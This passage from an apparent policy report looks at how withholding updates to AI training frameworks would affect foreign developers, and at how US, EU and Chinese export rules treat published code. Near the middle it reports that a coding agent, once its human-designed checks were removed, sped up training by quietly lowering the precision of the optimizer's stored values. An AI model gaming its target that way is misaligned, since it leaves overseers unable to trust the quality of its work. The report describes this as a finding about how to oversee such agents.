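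The formula also assumes that the run never stops. Reflection's run restarted 103 times in 21.9 days. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to produce its first new training step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. Only 77% of the total time went into steps that counted towards the final model. At that rate, the illustrative 90-day run would take 117 days. Reflection relaunched the job for the last fifth of the steps with better fault detection, a different checkpoint schedule and other fixes, and the share rose to 92.3%. Reflection had started with Megatron-LM's code but still had to learn from its own failures what to fix, as a developer with a homemade framework would.

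### How quickly existing copies would age

Only a developer with no framework at all would bear those losses in full. Nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, so a government could at most cut developers off from future updates. How much that would set them back depends on how soon the old code becomes a handicap.

Training code becomes outdated mainly because new chips come out. The parts most sensitive to a change of chip are kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip. Attention, for example, uses units that multiply matrices, units that calculate exponentials, and memory that feeds them both, all at once. A fast kernel schedules the work so that all three stay busy. If the next chip speeds up one of them more than the others, the old schedule leaves the faster part idle some of the time. This happened with Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation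 that includes the B200 and GB300. Its matrix units gained more speed than its exponential units or its fast on-chip memory, according to *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026).

The history of FlashAttention, a widely used open family of attention kernels, suggests how large the loss could be. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that the second version reached 225 trillion operations a second on an A100, or 72% of the chip's peak. The same code reached up to 335 trillion on the newer H100, but that chip's peak is about three times as high, so most of its capacity went unused. *KernelBench* (2025), a test of how well language models write kernels, reports a 47% fall in utilisation. Researchers then wrote a new algorithm for the H100 that ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the old one, according to *FlashAttention-3* (2024).

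A whole training run would slow down much less than that. When He and colleagues profiled the training of a small model on H100s, attention took 16.6% of the computing time, so running the attention kernel at half speed would increase total computing time by about 17%. Attention takes a larger share when the texts are longer. Matrix multiplication took 56% of the time, and developers mostly rely on the chip maker's libraries for it.

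Old code can also fail outright. While moving to Blackwell chips, Reflection found that FlashAttention-4 gave incorrect results for one of its model's dimensions. It halved that dimension, partly because more kernels supported the smaller size, and saw no loss of quality. Arcee, another US developer, trained Trinity Large on 2,048 new B300 chips with a modified TorchTitan. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), early development builds of PyTorch 2.10 did not fully support the B300, while later builds ran more slowly on it. The team searched the builds in between until it found one that worked well. Updating to PyTorch 2.11 later in the run made training about 5% faster.

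A developer that kept its old chips would avoid most of these problems, since frozen code runs as well on an H100 in 2028 as it did in 2026. Withholding updates would do the most harm to a company that could buy new American chips but could not get the software written for them. A developer that export controls had already cut off from those chips would have little use for the updates.

Outsiders can also update the frameworks. ByteDance, Reflection and Arcee all maintain modified versions of open frameworks. *Libtt* (2026) describes software that runs TorchTitan on processors from Tenstorrent, a smaller chip company, without changing TorchTitan's source code. It translates the framework's calls into operations that the new chips support and supplies kernels for the slowest parts. The demonstration used only four chips, but it suggests how a third party could adapt a frozen framework to hardware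 that its developers never supported. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists needed months of manual work to optimise attention for Blackwell. A group without the original developers' updates might fall behind by a similar period with each new generation of chips.

### Frameworks from outside the United States

Huawei's MindSpore is the most complete alternative. It does the work of both PyTorch and a training framework, and Huawei designed it for its own Ascend chips. The state-owned operator China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview entirely with MindSpore on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. China Telecom released the model's weights and a 32-page report on how to run such a cluster, so other users of Ascend chips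 now have a guide as well as the software.

Utilisation on Ascend chips looks respectable. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei reached 30.0% when it trained a large mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 chips. In June 2026 a Shenzhen group that included Huawei reached 34.9% on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips while further training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an existing model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The group had needed a month to get the job running stably, according to 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026), and the project lasted just over 1,500 steps, much shorter than a full training run. Both figures are higher than Reflection's 21%, but the percentages are measured against different chips' peak speeds. At 21%, a GB300 still does about 470 trillion useful operations a second.

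Training models on domestic chips is not yet easy for Chinese developers. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had done well at running finished models but were struggling with the more complex job of training them. Later that month, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) described a growing number of Chinese laboratories trying to move earlier stages of training to domestic chips. Neither article distinguishes problems caused by weak software from those caused by weak or scarce hardware.

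Huawei also offers a second set of tools, MindSpeed, for developers who prefer PyTorch. *MindVL* (2025) explains that Huawei's engineers built the core of MindSpeed on NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, so this substitute began as American open code. If NVIDIA stopped publishing updates, Huawei would keep the code it had but would have to write later improvements itself. Parts of MindSpeed were still immature in 2025. For example, the component for models that handle images had no robust way to resume an interrupted run, so the MindVL team wrote its own extension.

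In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts at a task, Huawei has less need for other developers' frameworks. *MindSpeed RL* (2025) reports that Huawei's framework of the same name kept 81.1% of the speed-up that perfect scaling would give on 192 Ascend chips, compared with 40.4% for VeRL, an open framework that began at ByteDance. Huawei ran the comparison on its own hardware, so VeRL might do better on other chips.

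A company that owns NVIDIA chips could not simply switch to software made for Ascend. It might turn to DeepSeek, which trains on NVIDIA hardware and has published parts of its training code. One part, DualPipe, schedules work so that chips process one batch of text while exchanging data for another. PithTrain's developers found that the public version contained only the outline of the schedule, so they had to write the code that overlaps calculation and communication themselves. DeepSeek's release saved them some design work but was far from a complete framework. For NVIDIA chips, the most practical non-American substitute would probably be a copy of Megatron-LM maintained outside the United States.

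### AI agents that write training software

The illustration assumes that people write the replacement. In 2026 AI agents began to do much of this work, at first with poor results. In January *VibeTensor* (2026) presented a system similar to PyTorch that agents wrote, with builds and tests to check their work. It ran 1.7 to 6.2 times slower than PyTorch, according to He and colleagues, though its developers did not aim for record speed.

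Agents did better on single kernels. Chen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, let an agent improve an attention kernel for the B200 for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the one in NVIDIA's closed library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. The agent then adapted it to a common variant of attention in another 30 minutes. The agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code, so it did not have to rediscover what the specialists had learned, but a developer with ageing code would also be improving an existing kernel.

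Agents can also extend whole frameworks. In tests for *PithTrain*, a coding agent added four recently published model designs to Megatron-LM, TorchTitan and PithTrain. Every attempt succeeded, and the median time ranged from 38 minutes to 2 hours 21 minutes, depending on the design and framework. The agent had access to published reference code for each design and worked on a single server with eight chips.

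The system built by He and colleagues went furthest, writing a complete training framework for one model on one type of chip. It first runs an existing framework and records the intermediate results, such as gradients and optimizer states. An agent then writes new code from scratch until its results match the recorded ones bit for bit. On eight chips, the code at this stage ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed. The agent may then rearrange the calculations for speed, as long as test runs show that the model still learns equally well. The agent cannot edit the tests, and a second agent looks for signs of cheating.

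The resulting software beat the established framework in all seven combinations of model and chip. On H100s, its utilisation was 4.7% to 17.7% higher than Megatron-LM's in relative terms. On Ascend chips, it was 15.5% higher than MindSpeed's for one model and 33.2% higher than PyTorch's for another. In one case, the agent overtook Megatron-LM after about ten hours and reached its best result within another two or three days. At $2 an hour each, the 16 chips in that test would cost less than $3,000 even if they all ran the whole time, excluding the agent's fees. The team tested three of the new frameworks in longer training runs, and they produced models about as good as the originals did.

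Most of these experiments used Claude models from the US company Anthropic, and a government could also restrict access to those models. The exception was the smallest test, a model with 130 million parameters on two Ascend chips, for which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 wrote the software.

The human-designed checks were essential. When He and colleagues removed them, the agent sped up training by storing the optimizer's numbers less precisely, and no one could tell from the run whether this harmed the model. The method also needs an existing framework to copy. That is a small obstacle while old versions of Megatron-LM still circulate, but it would matter more for a new chip that no available framework supported.

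If agents cut the cost of the $4.8 million rewrite by 90%, it would fall from 54% of the cost of the illustrative run to about 5%. Small developers would gain most, because the fixed cost takes up a larger share of their budgets. But He and colleagues have not yet shown that this is possible for large models. Their largest model had 16 billion parameters, their largest test used 32 chips, and they did not study how to maintain the software over time. Many of the faults that delayed Upstage and Reflection appeared only on much larger clusters, so an agent would need access to such clusters to find them. A week of testing on the illustration's 2,048 chips would cost about $690,000.

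## How export rules treat published software

Huawei has been on the US government's Entity List, a register of restricted foreign organisations, since May 2019, so sending it an item covered by US export regulations requires a licence. Huawei's engineers could still build MindSpeed on NVIDIA's Megatron-LM because NVIDIA had made the code public, and the regulations do not apply to software that anyone may obtain and pass on. This rule, the published exclusion, largely determines which training frameworks the US government could withhold under its current powers.

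### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A training framework is software, while an internal guide to tuning it for a new chip would be technology.

Sending software out of the United States is an export, whether it travels on a disk, by email or as a download. Showing source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, to a foreign national inside the country is also an export, known as a "deemed export". The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version that machines run. If a foreign engineer reads source code on a colleague's screen, the regulations treat that as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Holders of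 US green cards and people with refugee status do not count as foreign for this purpose. An American laboratory that employs engineers on work visas may therefore be routinely exporting its private framework.

Not every export needs a licence. An exporter first checks whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the regulations apply to it. They apply to nearly everything in the United States, to American-made items anywhere in the world, and to some foreign products that contain enough controlled American content or were made with certain American technology. If the item is subject to the EAR, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, which sets out the kinds of item that need a licence for particular countries. An item that is not listed is classed as EAR99. Exporters can send it to most places without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, to organisations such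 as Huawei, or for prohibited uses such as making weapons.

A training framework would probably be EAR99 even if its owner kept it secret. The list's computing entries mostly cover chips, computers and the software for designing or manufacturing them, and a program that divides model training among finished chips does not obviously fit. An American company could therefore send a private framework to a customer in South Korea today without a license. To control private frameworks generally, BIS would first have to write a list entry for them. Even then, the exclusion for published software would exempt Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed.

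### The test for published software

An exporter first has to ask whether software is subject to the EAR, and published software is not. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule as of 13 August 2026, counts unclassified software and technology as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". For example, an owner can publish software by posting it on a public website, placing it in a public library, handing it out without limit at an open conference, or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants to buy.

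Software that costs money still counts as published if anyone can get it and pass it on. The rule has narrow exceptions for certain encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun, but neither covers a training framework.

The rule also covers some work that is not yet public. An author can send a manuscript, dataset, formula or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, as long as the author intends to make the material public if the journal or conference accepts it. Without this provision, an American researcher might need a licence to send a draft on training methods to a reviewer in Beijing, even though anyone there could read the published paper a few months later.

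Excluding software from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) frees it from more restrictions than a licence exception does. An exception lets an exporter supply an item without a licence, but the item remains subject to the EAR, and exporters generally cannot use exceptions to supply companies on the Entity List. Excluded software is not subject to that list or to the EAR's restrictions on particular uses of an item.

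### Applying the test to a training framework

Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed clearly count as published. Both are in public code repositories, where anyone can download them without identifying themselves. Their licences let users copy, change and share the code, and the requirement to keep copyright notices does not limit who may receive it. An American company could therefore email either framework to Huawei without an export licence.

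The exclusion also affects software built on the published code. A foreign product can fall under the EAR if it contains enough American content, but regulators count only content that the regulations control. ByteDance built its private MegaScale framework on Megatron-LM, but because Megatron-LM is not subject to the EAR, its use does not give the US government jurisdiction over MegaScale. Even if NVIDIA deleted the repository, it would not help much, because people would still have copies they received without restriction.

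If an American laboratory instead keeps the same code on its own servers, the code is subject to the EAR, and giving a foreign national on the staff access to it counts as a deemed export. While the framework is classified as EAR99, few of these exports need a licence. If BIS added an entry for training frameworks to its control list, the laboratory might have to get licences for some of its own engineers or keep them away from the code.

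If the laboratory shares the code privately with one foreign partner, it makes an ordinary export, and whether it needs a licence depends on who the partner is. A Korean university could receive EAR99 software without a licence, but an export to Huawei would need one. A confidentiality agreement would rule out any argument that the code is public, because it restricts further dissemination. The partner could receive the material more freely as a co-author of a paper that the two intend to publish. But the provision for work awaiting publication refers to manuscripts, algorithms and other representations of knowledge, and it is not clear that a complete working framework would qualify if the paper only describes it.

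Code behind a sign-up page is harder to classify. If anyone who enters an email address gets access, the code is still available to the public, like a subscription that anyone can buy. If the owner turns away applicants because of their nationality, employer or plans, the code probably doesn't count as published. Meta's application process for OPT-175B's weights worked in a similar way. Code also wouldn't count as published if the owner admitted everyone but forbade them to share it.

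Free software does not always count as published under the Export Administration Regulations. NVIDIA's licence for CUDA limits how users may redistribute it, so CUDA may remain subject to the regulations even though it is free. If so, the US government would have a stronger legal basis for restricting CUDA than for restricting the open frameworks that run on it.

These distinctions give developers an incentive to release their code to everyone. A company worried about misuse might want to give its framework only to people it has checked, but the code then stays under the export regulations and the company becomes responsible for where each copy goes. Posting the code publicly removes most of that responsibility. The restricted release therefore carries more legal risk, at least once the code is on the control list or an applicant is on the Entity List.

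The exclusion covers only material that its owner has made public, so a company that publishes its framework still has to watch what it sends privately. An NVIDIA engineer who answers a question about Megatron-LM on a public forum is publishing the answer. If the engineer emails Huawei unpublished advice on making the framework run faster, the email may contain technology that needs a licence. Private improvements to a public framework, such as Reflection's in-house modifications of Megatron-LM, also stay under the EAR until their owner releases them.

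### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the European Union

Most other countries that make advanced AI hardware have a similar rule, because they work from the same list. That list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states to control exports of weapons and of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and most EU members, but not China. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each member puts the agreed list into its own law.

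A general note to the Wassenaar list exempts software "in the public domain" from all of the list's software entries. The list defines this as software that people can obtain without restrictions on its further dissemination, and copyright restrictions do not disqualify it. In copyright law, the phrase describes works that nobody owns, but under the Wassenaar definition open-source frameworks qualify even though NVIDIA and Microsoft own the copyright. A separate note exempts public-domain technology and basic scientific research.

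The Wassenaar note also exempts software that shops or websites sell to the public without restriction and that buyers can install without much help from the supplier. A closed product such as CUDA might qualify even if its licence keeps it out of the public domain. The United States implements this exemption through a licence exception, so such mass-market software stays subject to the EAR and the Entity List still applies to it.

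The EU adopted the Wassenaar notes and definitions in Annex I of its dual-use regulation (2021/821). Under the regulation, sending listed software electronically to someone outside the EU is an export, and so is making it available for people there to download. The regulation has no general counterpart to the American deemed export, so a German company can usually show its source code to a Chinese employee in Munich without a licence.

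The European exemption is also narrower than the American one, because it only takes public-domain software off the EU's control list, while the American exemption takes published software out of the regulations altogether. Article 4 of the EU regulation lets governments demand a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows, or the authorities warn, that a buyer may use them for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes, and it has no exemption for public-domain software. A government could try to use Article 4 against a company that sent a framework to a weapons laboratory, but the laboratory could download the same code itself.

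European rules are also less clear about whether someone needs a licence to make listed material public for the first time. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending an American journal a paper on how bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, partly because the paper's new findings were not yet in the public domain. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 but did not decide whether Fouchier had needed the licence, since he had already received it. Neither the EU nor Wassenaar lists training frameworks, so their developers do not face this problem now. If the EU listed them, it could cite the Dutch case to argue that it may review software before its release.

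### China's Announcement No. 48

China's government has proposed adding such a review to its rules. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts (商务部, 2026). The draft adds 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI: large models, agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

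China bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence to export others. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said the proposed revision would ban the export of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and restrict the export of AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented it as part of China's competition with Washington.

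The draft sets numerical thresholds for many of the technologies. The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions: training took at least 10^26 operations, the model has at least two trillion parameters, or its abilities rank among the world's top ten. A natural reading of "core technology" would include a developer's training code and its methods for making training efficient.

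These conditions catch quite different developers. The compute threshold, which matches the one in the revoked US executive order, is about 70 times the size of Solar Open's run. The parameter threshold is much easier for mixture-of-experts models to reach. Take a hypothetical model with two trillion parameters that uses 60 billion of them per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, it needs

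6 × 60 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations,

about a ninth of the compute threshold. The draft would restrict its core technology anyway. The ranking condition also depends on what competitors do. A developer could fall under the rule because a rival's model dropped down the rankings, and leave it again when other companies released something better.

The draft's rules on models trained on sensitive Chinese data apply regardless of model size. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, explains that the draft bans the export of any model that provides services after training on the country's "core data" and restricts the export of models trained on "important data".

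The entries on computing clusters come closest to training frameworks. 荣 reports that they apply to clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards and cover fast connections between chips, fault tolerance in distributed training, communication scheduling, and clusters that mix different kinds of chip. Training frameworks and their communication libraries do much of this work, apart from the physical connections. A Chinese company would need a licence to transfer the source code or copyright of such a cluster's management system to a foreign buyer, or to export the hardware and software of a complete 10,000-card computing centre, for instance to a customer in the Middle East.

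On that account, the draft would reach training software that the American control list does not clearly cover. ByteDance's private framework, MegaScale, is a plausible candidate, since the company has used it on more than 10,000 chips. China Telecom's system for training Xing4.1-Preview ran on 8,192 chips, below the threshold. But software that works on 8,000 chips may also work on 12,000, so the draft's reach depends heavily on whether officials judge software by the cluster a company has run it on or by the largest cluster it could handle.

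The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases, academic papers or similar routes. MindSpore and the published parts of DeepSeek's training code therefore stay outside the catalogue, as Megatron-LM stays outside the EAR. 荣 applies the same reasoning to models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed two trillion parameters, but the restrictions would have no real effect on their open versions. ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the threshold, but its developer, Baidu, cannot use the exemption because the model is closed.

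### What happens when a Chinese developer publishes something new

An American company can publish a private framework without telling BIS, and the code is outside the regulations once it is posted. In China, the spokesperson said, releasing listed AI technology as open source would be a form of technology export. The release would qualify for "automatic licensing", which lets the developer go ahead almost as soon as it files the paperwork.

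| Situation | United States | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Framework is already public | Outside the regulations | Outside the catalogue |
| Developer publishes listed code for the first time | No filing or licence, with narrow exceptions | Developer files and receives an automatic licence |
| Developer sends private code to one foreign company | Licence depends on the code, the recipient and the use | Licence if the code is restricted |
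| Foreign customer uses a model over a network without receiving a copy | Customer does not receive the code | Not an export of model technology |

Automatic licensing would also cover Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, do joint research with foreign resources, or help write international standards. A company that installs a restricted model overseas would be exporting technology, but could use this easier procedure if the model stayed on the company's own foreign cloud. Offering hosted access, phone apps or light versions that run on a customer's device does not count as exporting model technology. The strictest rules would therefore apply to private transfers that give a foreign organisation possession or control of the technology.

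A recent takeover probably influenced that choice. Manus, which had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company. In April 2026 Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal. Rong argues that the case helped shape the new controls. That influence would explain why the temporary registration system that China's Ministry of Commerce introduced with the draft covers any change that puts the owner of a listed technology under foreign control, as well as sales and licences to foreign users.

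This registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and they must also register exports already under way. On the form, they state the recipient, destination country, purpose and price. An open-source release has no fixed recipient or destination and usually no price, so the form suits a contract between two companies much better than a public download.

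Registration has not kept large developers from publishing. 玉渊谭天 reported on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The report comes from a source close to the government and covers only two prominent companies. Smaller developers may find it harder to tell whether they must register. Lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told 玉渊谭天 that companies now wanted clearer practical guidance.

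An automatic licence would make little immediate difference to people who download Chinese training software, because they would get the code at about the same time and could keep it. However, the Chinese government would know which listed technologies a company was about to release and would have a procedure it could make stricter. If officials replaced the automatic licence with a case-by-case decision, they could delay or prevent a release without first having to establish that publication counts as an export.

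Enforcement would also be fairly easy for software that developers publish under their own names. Unlike a private transfer, which a company can hide, an open release is public, so officials can check whether the company registered it. An anonymous leak would be much harder to deal with. The procedure also applies only to technology on the list, so a mid-sized company could publish its framework for a few hundred chips without any filing, and that framework might be all another company of that size needs.

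### Why governments exempt published code

The exemption exists partly because a licensing system needs exporters who know what they are sending and to whom. The owner of a public framework usually does not know who downloads it, and anyone who does can pass on a copy within seconds. To restrict Megatron-LM after publication, the US government would have to pursue everyone who held a copy, including people in countries with no such rule. The restriction would burden law-abiding American companies and universities but have little effect on Huawei, which already has the code.

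This argument is strong for code that is already public but much weaker for the next version, which only its developers hold. China's draft distinguishes between the two. The United States restricts neither, and its reasons for not restricting the next version have more to do with research and speech than with enforcement.

American research policy has favoured openness since the Cold War. In 1985 the Reagan administration directed, in National Security Decision Directive 189, that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government was to classify the work rather than impose lesser restrictions. The EAR likewise exclude the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, as well as software that is already public. Universities depend on these exclusions because their laboratories employ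 many foreign students. Without them, a professor might need a licence to show a doctoral student from China the source code of a framework that the student could download in China.

A rule that required developers to get permission before publishing code could also conflict with free speech protections. American courts are particularly suspicious of such requirements, and in 1990s disputes over encryption, judges accepted that source code can be protected speech. The government would have a better chance of defending a ban on private transfers to named foreign companies, because it would restrict business transactions more than public expression.

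BIS could narrow the exclusion for published software without a new law, because the exclusion is part of a regulation. It has amended section 734.7 three times since issuing the current version in June 2016. An amendment covering training frameworks would still have to survive a challenge in court. Even then, it could in practice restrict access only to later versions of the frameworks already published.

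## Past attempts to restrict code that was already public

The US government has tried to control encryption programs, files for printing guns, and a cryptocurrency service called Tornado Cash when people could already download the code. Copies stayed in circulation each time, although the rules changed how some companies behaved. The court rulings that followed are the best guide to how judges would treat a rule on training frameworks.

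### Encryption software

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It let anyone with a home computer encrypt email so strongly that intelligence agencies could not easily read it. The State Department classed such software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Copies of PGP soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 and closed it in January 1996 without bringing charges, and PGP remained available throughout. The government did not apply its export controls to printed books, so supporters later published PGP's source code on paper, shipped the books abroad and scanned them to produce an international version.

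Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The Commerce Department took over licensing of civilian encryption in late 1996 and kept the requirement for software, including software posted online. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal.

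In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that this licensing system violated the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US constitution. They called it a prior restraint, a rule that lets officials block expression before anyone publishes it. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. A licensing system for speech therefore needed short, fixed deadlines and prompt court review, and the government had to carry the burden of justifying a ban in court. The judges stressed that their holding was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

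That opinion no longer binds any court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The case went back to the trial court, which ruled in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new rules. Had it stood, the best-known ruling against export licences for code would have bound federal courts in California and Washington, the home states of NVIDIA and Microsoft, which own Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed respectively.

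Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written for teaching. The Commerce Department decided that he could export a printed book chapter containing such code but would need a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges pointed to intermediate scrutiny, a test under which the government may restrict speech to serve an important interest if it shows that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". They did not decide whether the export rules passed this test, and sent the case back because the rules had just changed. The ruling still stands, so federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee must treat source code as protected, but they can still uphold a licence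 requirement.

The government had more success against Phil Karn, an engineer who wanted to export a disk of encryption code that had already appeared in a book. A trial judge in Washington, DC, upheld the restriction in 1996, assuming for the sake of argument that the code was speech. An appeal court sent the case back without settling the question. While all three cases were still open, the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, noted that the courts were split.

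The Commerce Department interrupted these cases in January 2000 by letting people publish encryption source code without waiting for approval, as long as they notified the government. Section 742.15(b) of the export regulations still contains a weaker version of that rule. Since 2021, publishers of most encryption source code have not had to notify anyone. They must still email a copy of the code or its web address to BIS and the National Security Agency if it uses "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means secret or proprietary methods that no recognised standards body has approved. Officials can learn about new methods through this rule, but it does not let them stop the code's release.

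### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator in May 2013. Within days, the State Department ordered the company to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies spread through file-sharing sites. The company sued in 2015, and in 2016 an appeals court declined to suspend the restriction during the lawsuit, reasoning that releasing the files could permanently harm national security. The court did not rule on whether the files were speech.

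The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019) recounts that in April 2018 the government's lawyers were still defending the restriction as vital to national security, but later that month they agreed to a settlement allowing publication. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to block the settlement.

In January 2020 the US government moved most civilian guns, and the related software, from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's export rules. Those rules ordinarily exclude published software, which could have left gun files posted online uncontrolled, so Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote an exception. The bureau's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) explains that the aim was to control certain files posted online while leaving people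 free to communicate ideas about them.

Under the exception, section 734.7(c), a file that anyone can download stays subject to the export regulations only if it meets several conditions. It must be for producing a complete firearm or its frame or receiver, the central part that holds the mechanism. The firearm must fall under one of four entries on the control list. Someone must have posted the file online, and it must be ready to load into a 3D printer or other machine that can make the part.

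States opposed to the change argued that this was too narrow. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, by the gun-control group Everytown, quotes their objection that people could post design files and link to free software that converts them into printable ones. BIS's guidance is broader. According to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), a design file also needs a licence if a program can convert it with little or no further work by the user. This reading addresses much of the states' objection, though guidance is easier to challenge than the text of a regulation.

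The exception took full effect in May 2021, after a Ninth Circuit panel lifted an order that had blocked the change. According to Courthouse News, two judges concluded that courts lacked authority to review the transfer of the files between departments. Opponents of an export rule therefore have little room to argue that an agency reasoned badly, but they can still argue that the rule is unconstitutional.

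Defense Distributed now sends its gun design files through encrypted transfers and screens out people abroad. It also excludes people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence, because a 2018 state law bars distributing such files to unlicensed residents. The rules changed how a company determined to publish distributes its files, but older copies still circulate elsewhere on the internet.

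*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a challenge to New Jersey's law, is the most important recent ruling on code. A unanimous Third Circuit panel held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether code is covered, a court has to consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how people use it and what, if anything, it conveys. The panel rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison between source code and musical scores, writing that a score has no purely functional use.

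Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or what they expressed, so the court did not decide whether the First Amendment covers files for printing guns. The court's test binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeal courts now disagree about when code counts as speech (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026 (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

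BIS created the exception for gun files by amending its regulations, and it could add a similar paragraph to section 734.7 for software that trains AI models across many chips. That paragraph alone would make newly posted frameworks subject to the regulations, including the ban on unlicensed supply to Huawei and other companies on the Entity List. To require licences for most other countries, BIS would also have to add a new entry to the control list, whereas guns already had entries. The gun rule took 20 months from proposal to publication and drew nearly 3,000 comments, but BIS can move faster by issuing an interim rule, as it did for advanced chips in October 2022.

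### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash helps people hide where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit fixed amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw them to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. The pools are smart contracts, which are programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2020, the developers gave up the power to alter or stop many of these contracts.

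The Treasury Department put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list on 8 August 2022. It accused the service of laundering more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers, and made it illegal for Americans to deal with the listed addresses. GitHub, the code-hosting site, removed the project's source code and suspended its developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted a copy for teaching and research. In September the Treasury clarified that Americans could generally copy, discuss and publish the code, and GitHub restored it later that month.

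GitHub had therefore removed more than the Treasury thought its sanctions required. The contracts also kept running on Ethereum, although use of the service fell sharply once businesses and other users became wary of it.

Six users of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixing service, challenged the US sanctions on it in a lawsuit funded by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block foreigners' "property". The judges held that smart contracts (programs on a blockchain) that nobody can change are not property, because no one can own them or keep others from using them, which in AI governance terms makes them non-excludable. The court based its decision on the wording of that law, not on free speech. Export law expressly covers software, so a company fighting an export rule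 on training frameworks could not use the same argument.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The next month, a Texas judge declared the listing unlawful and barred the department from enforcing it.

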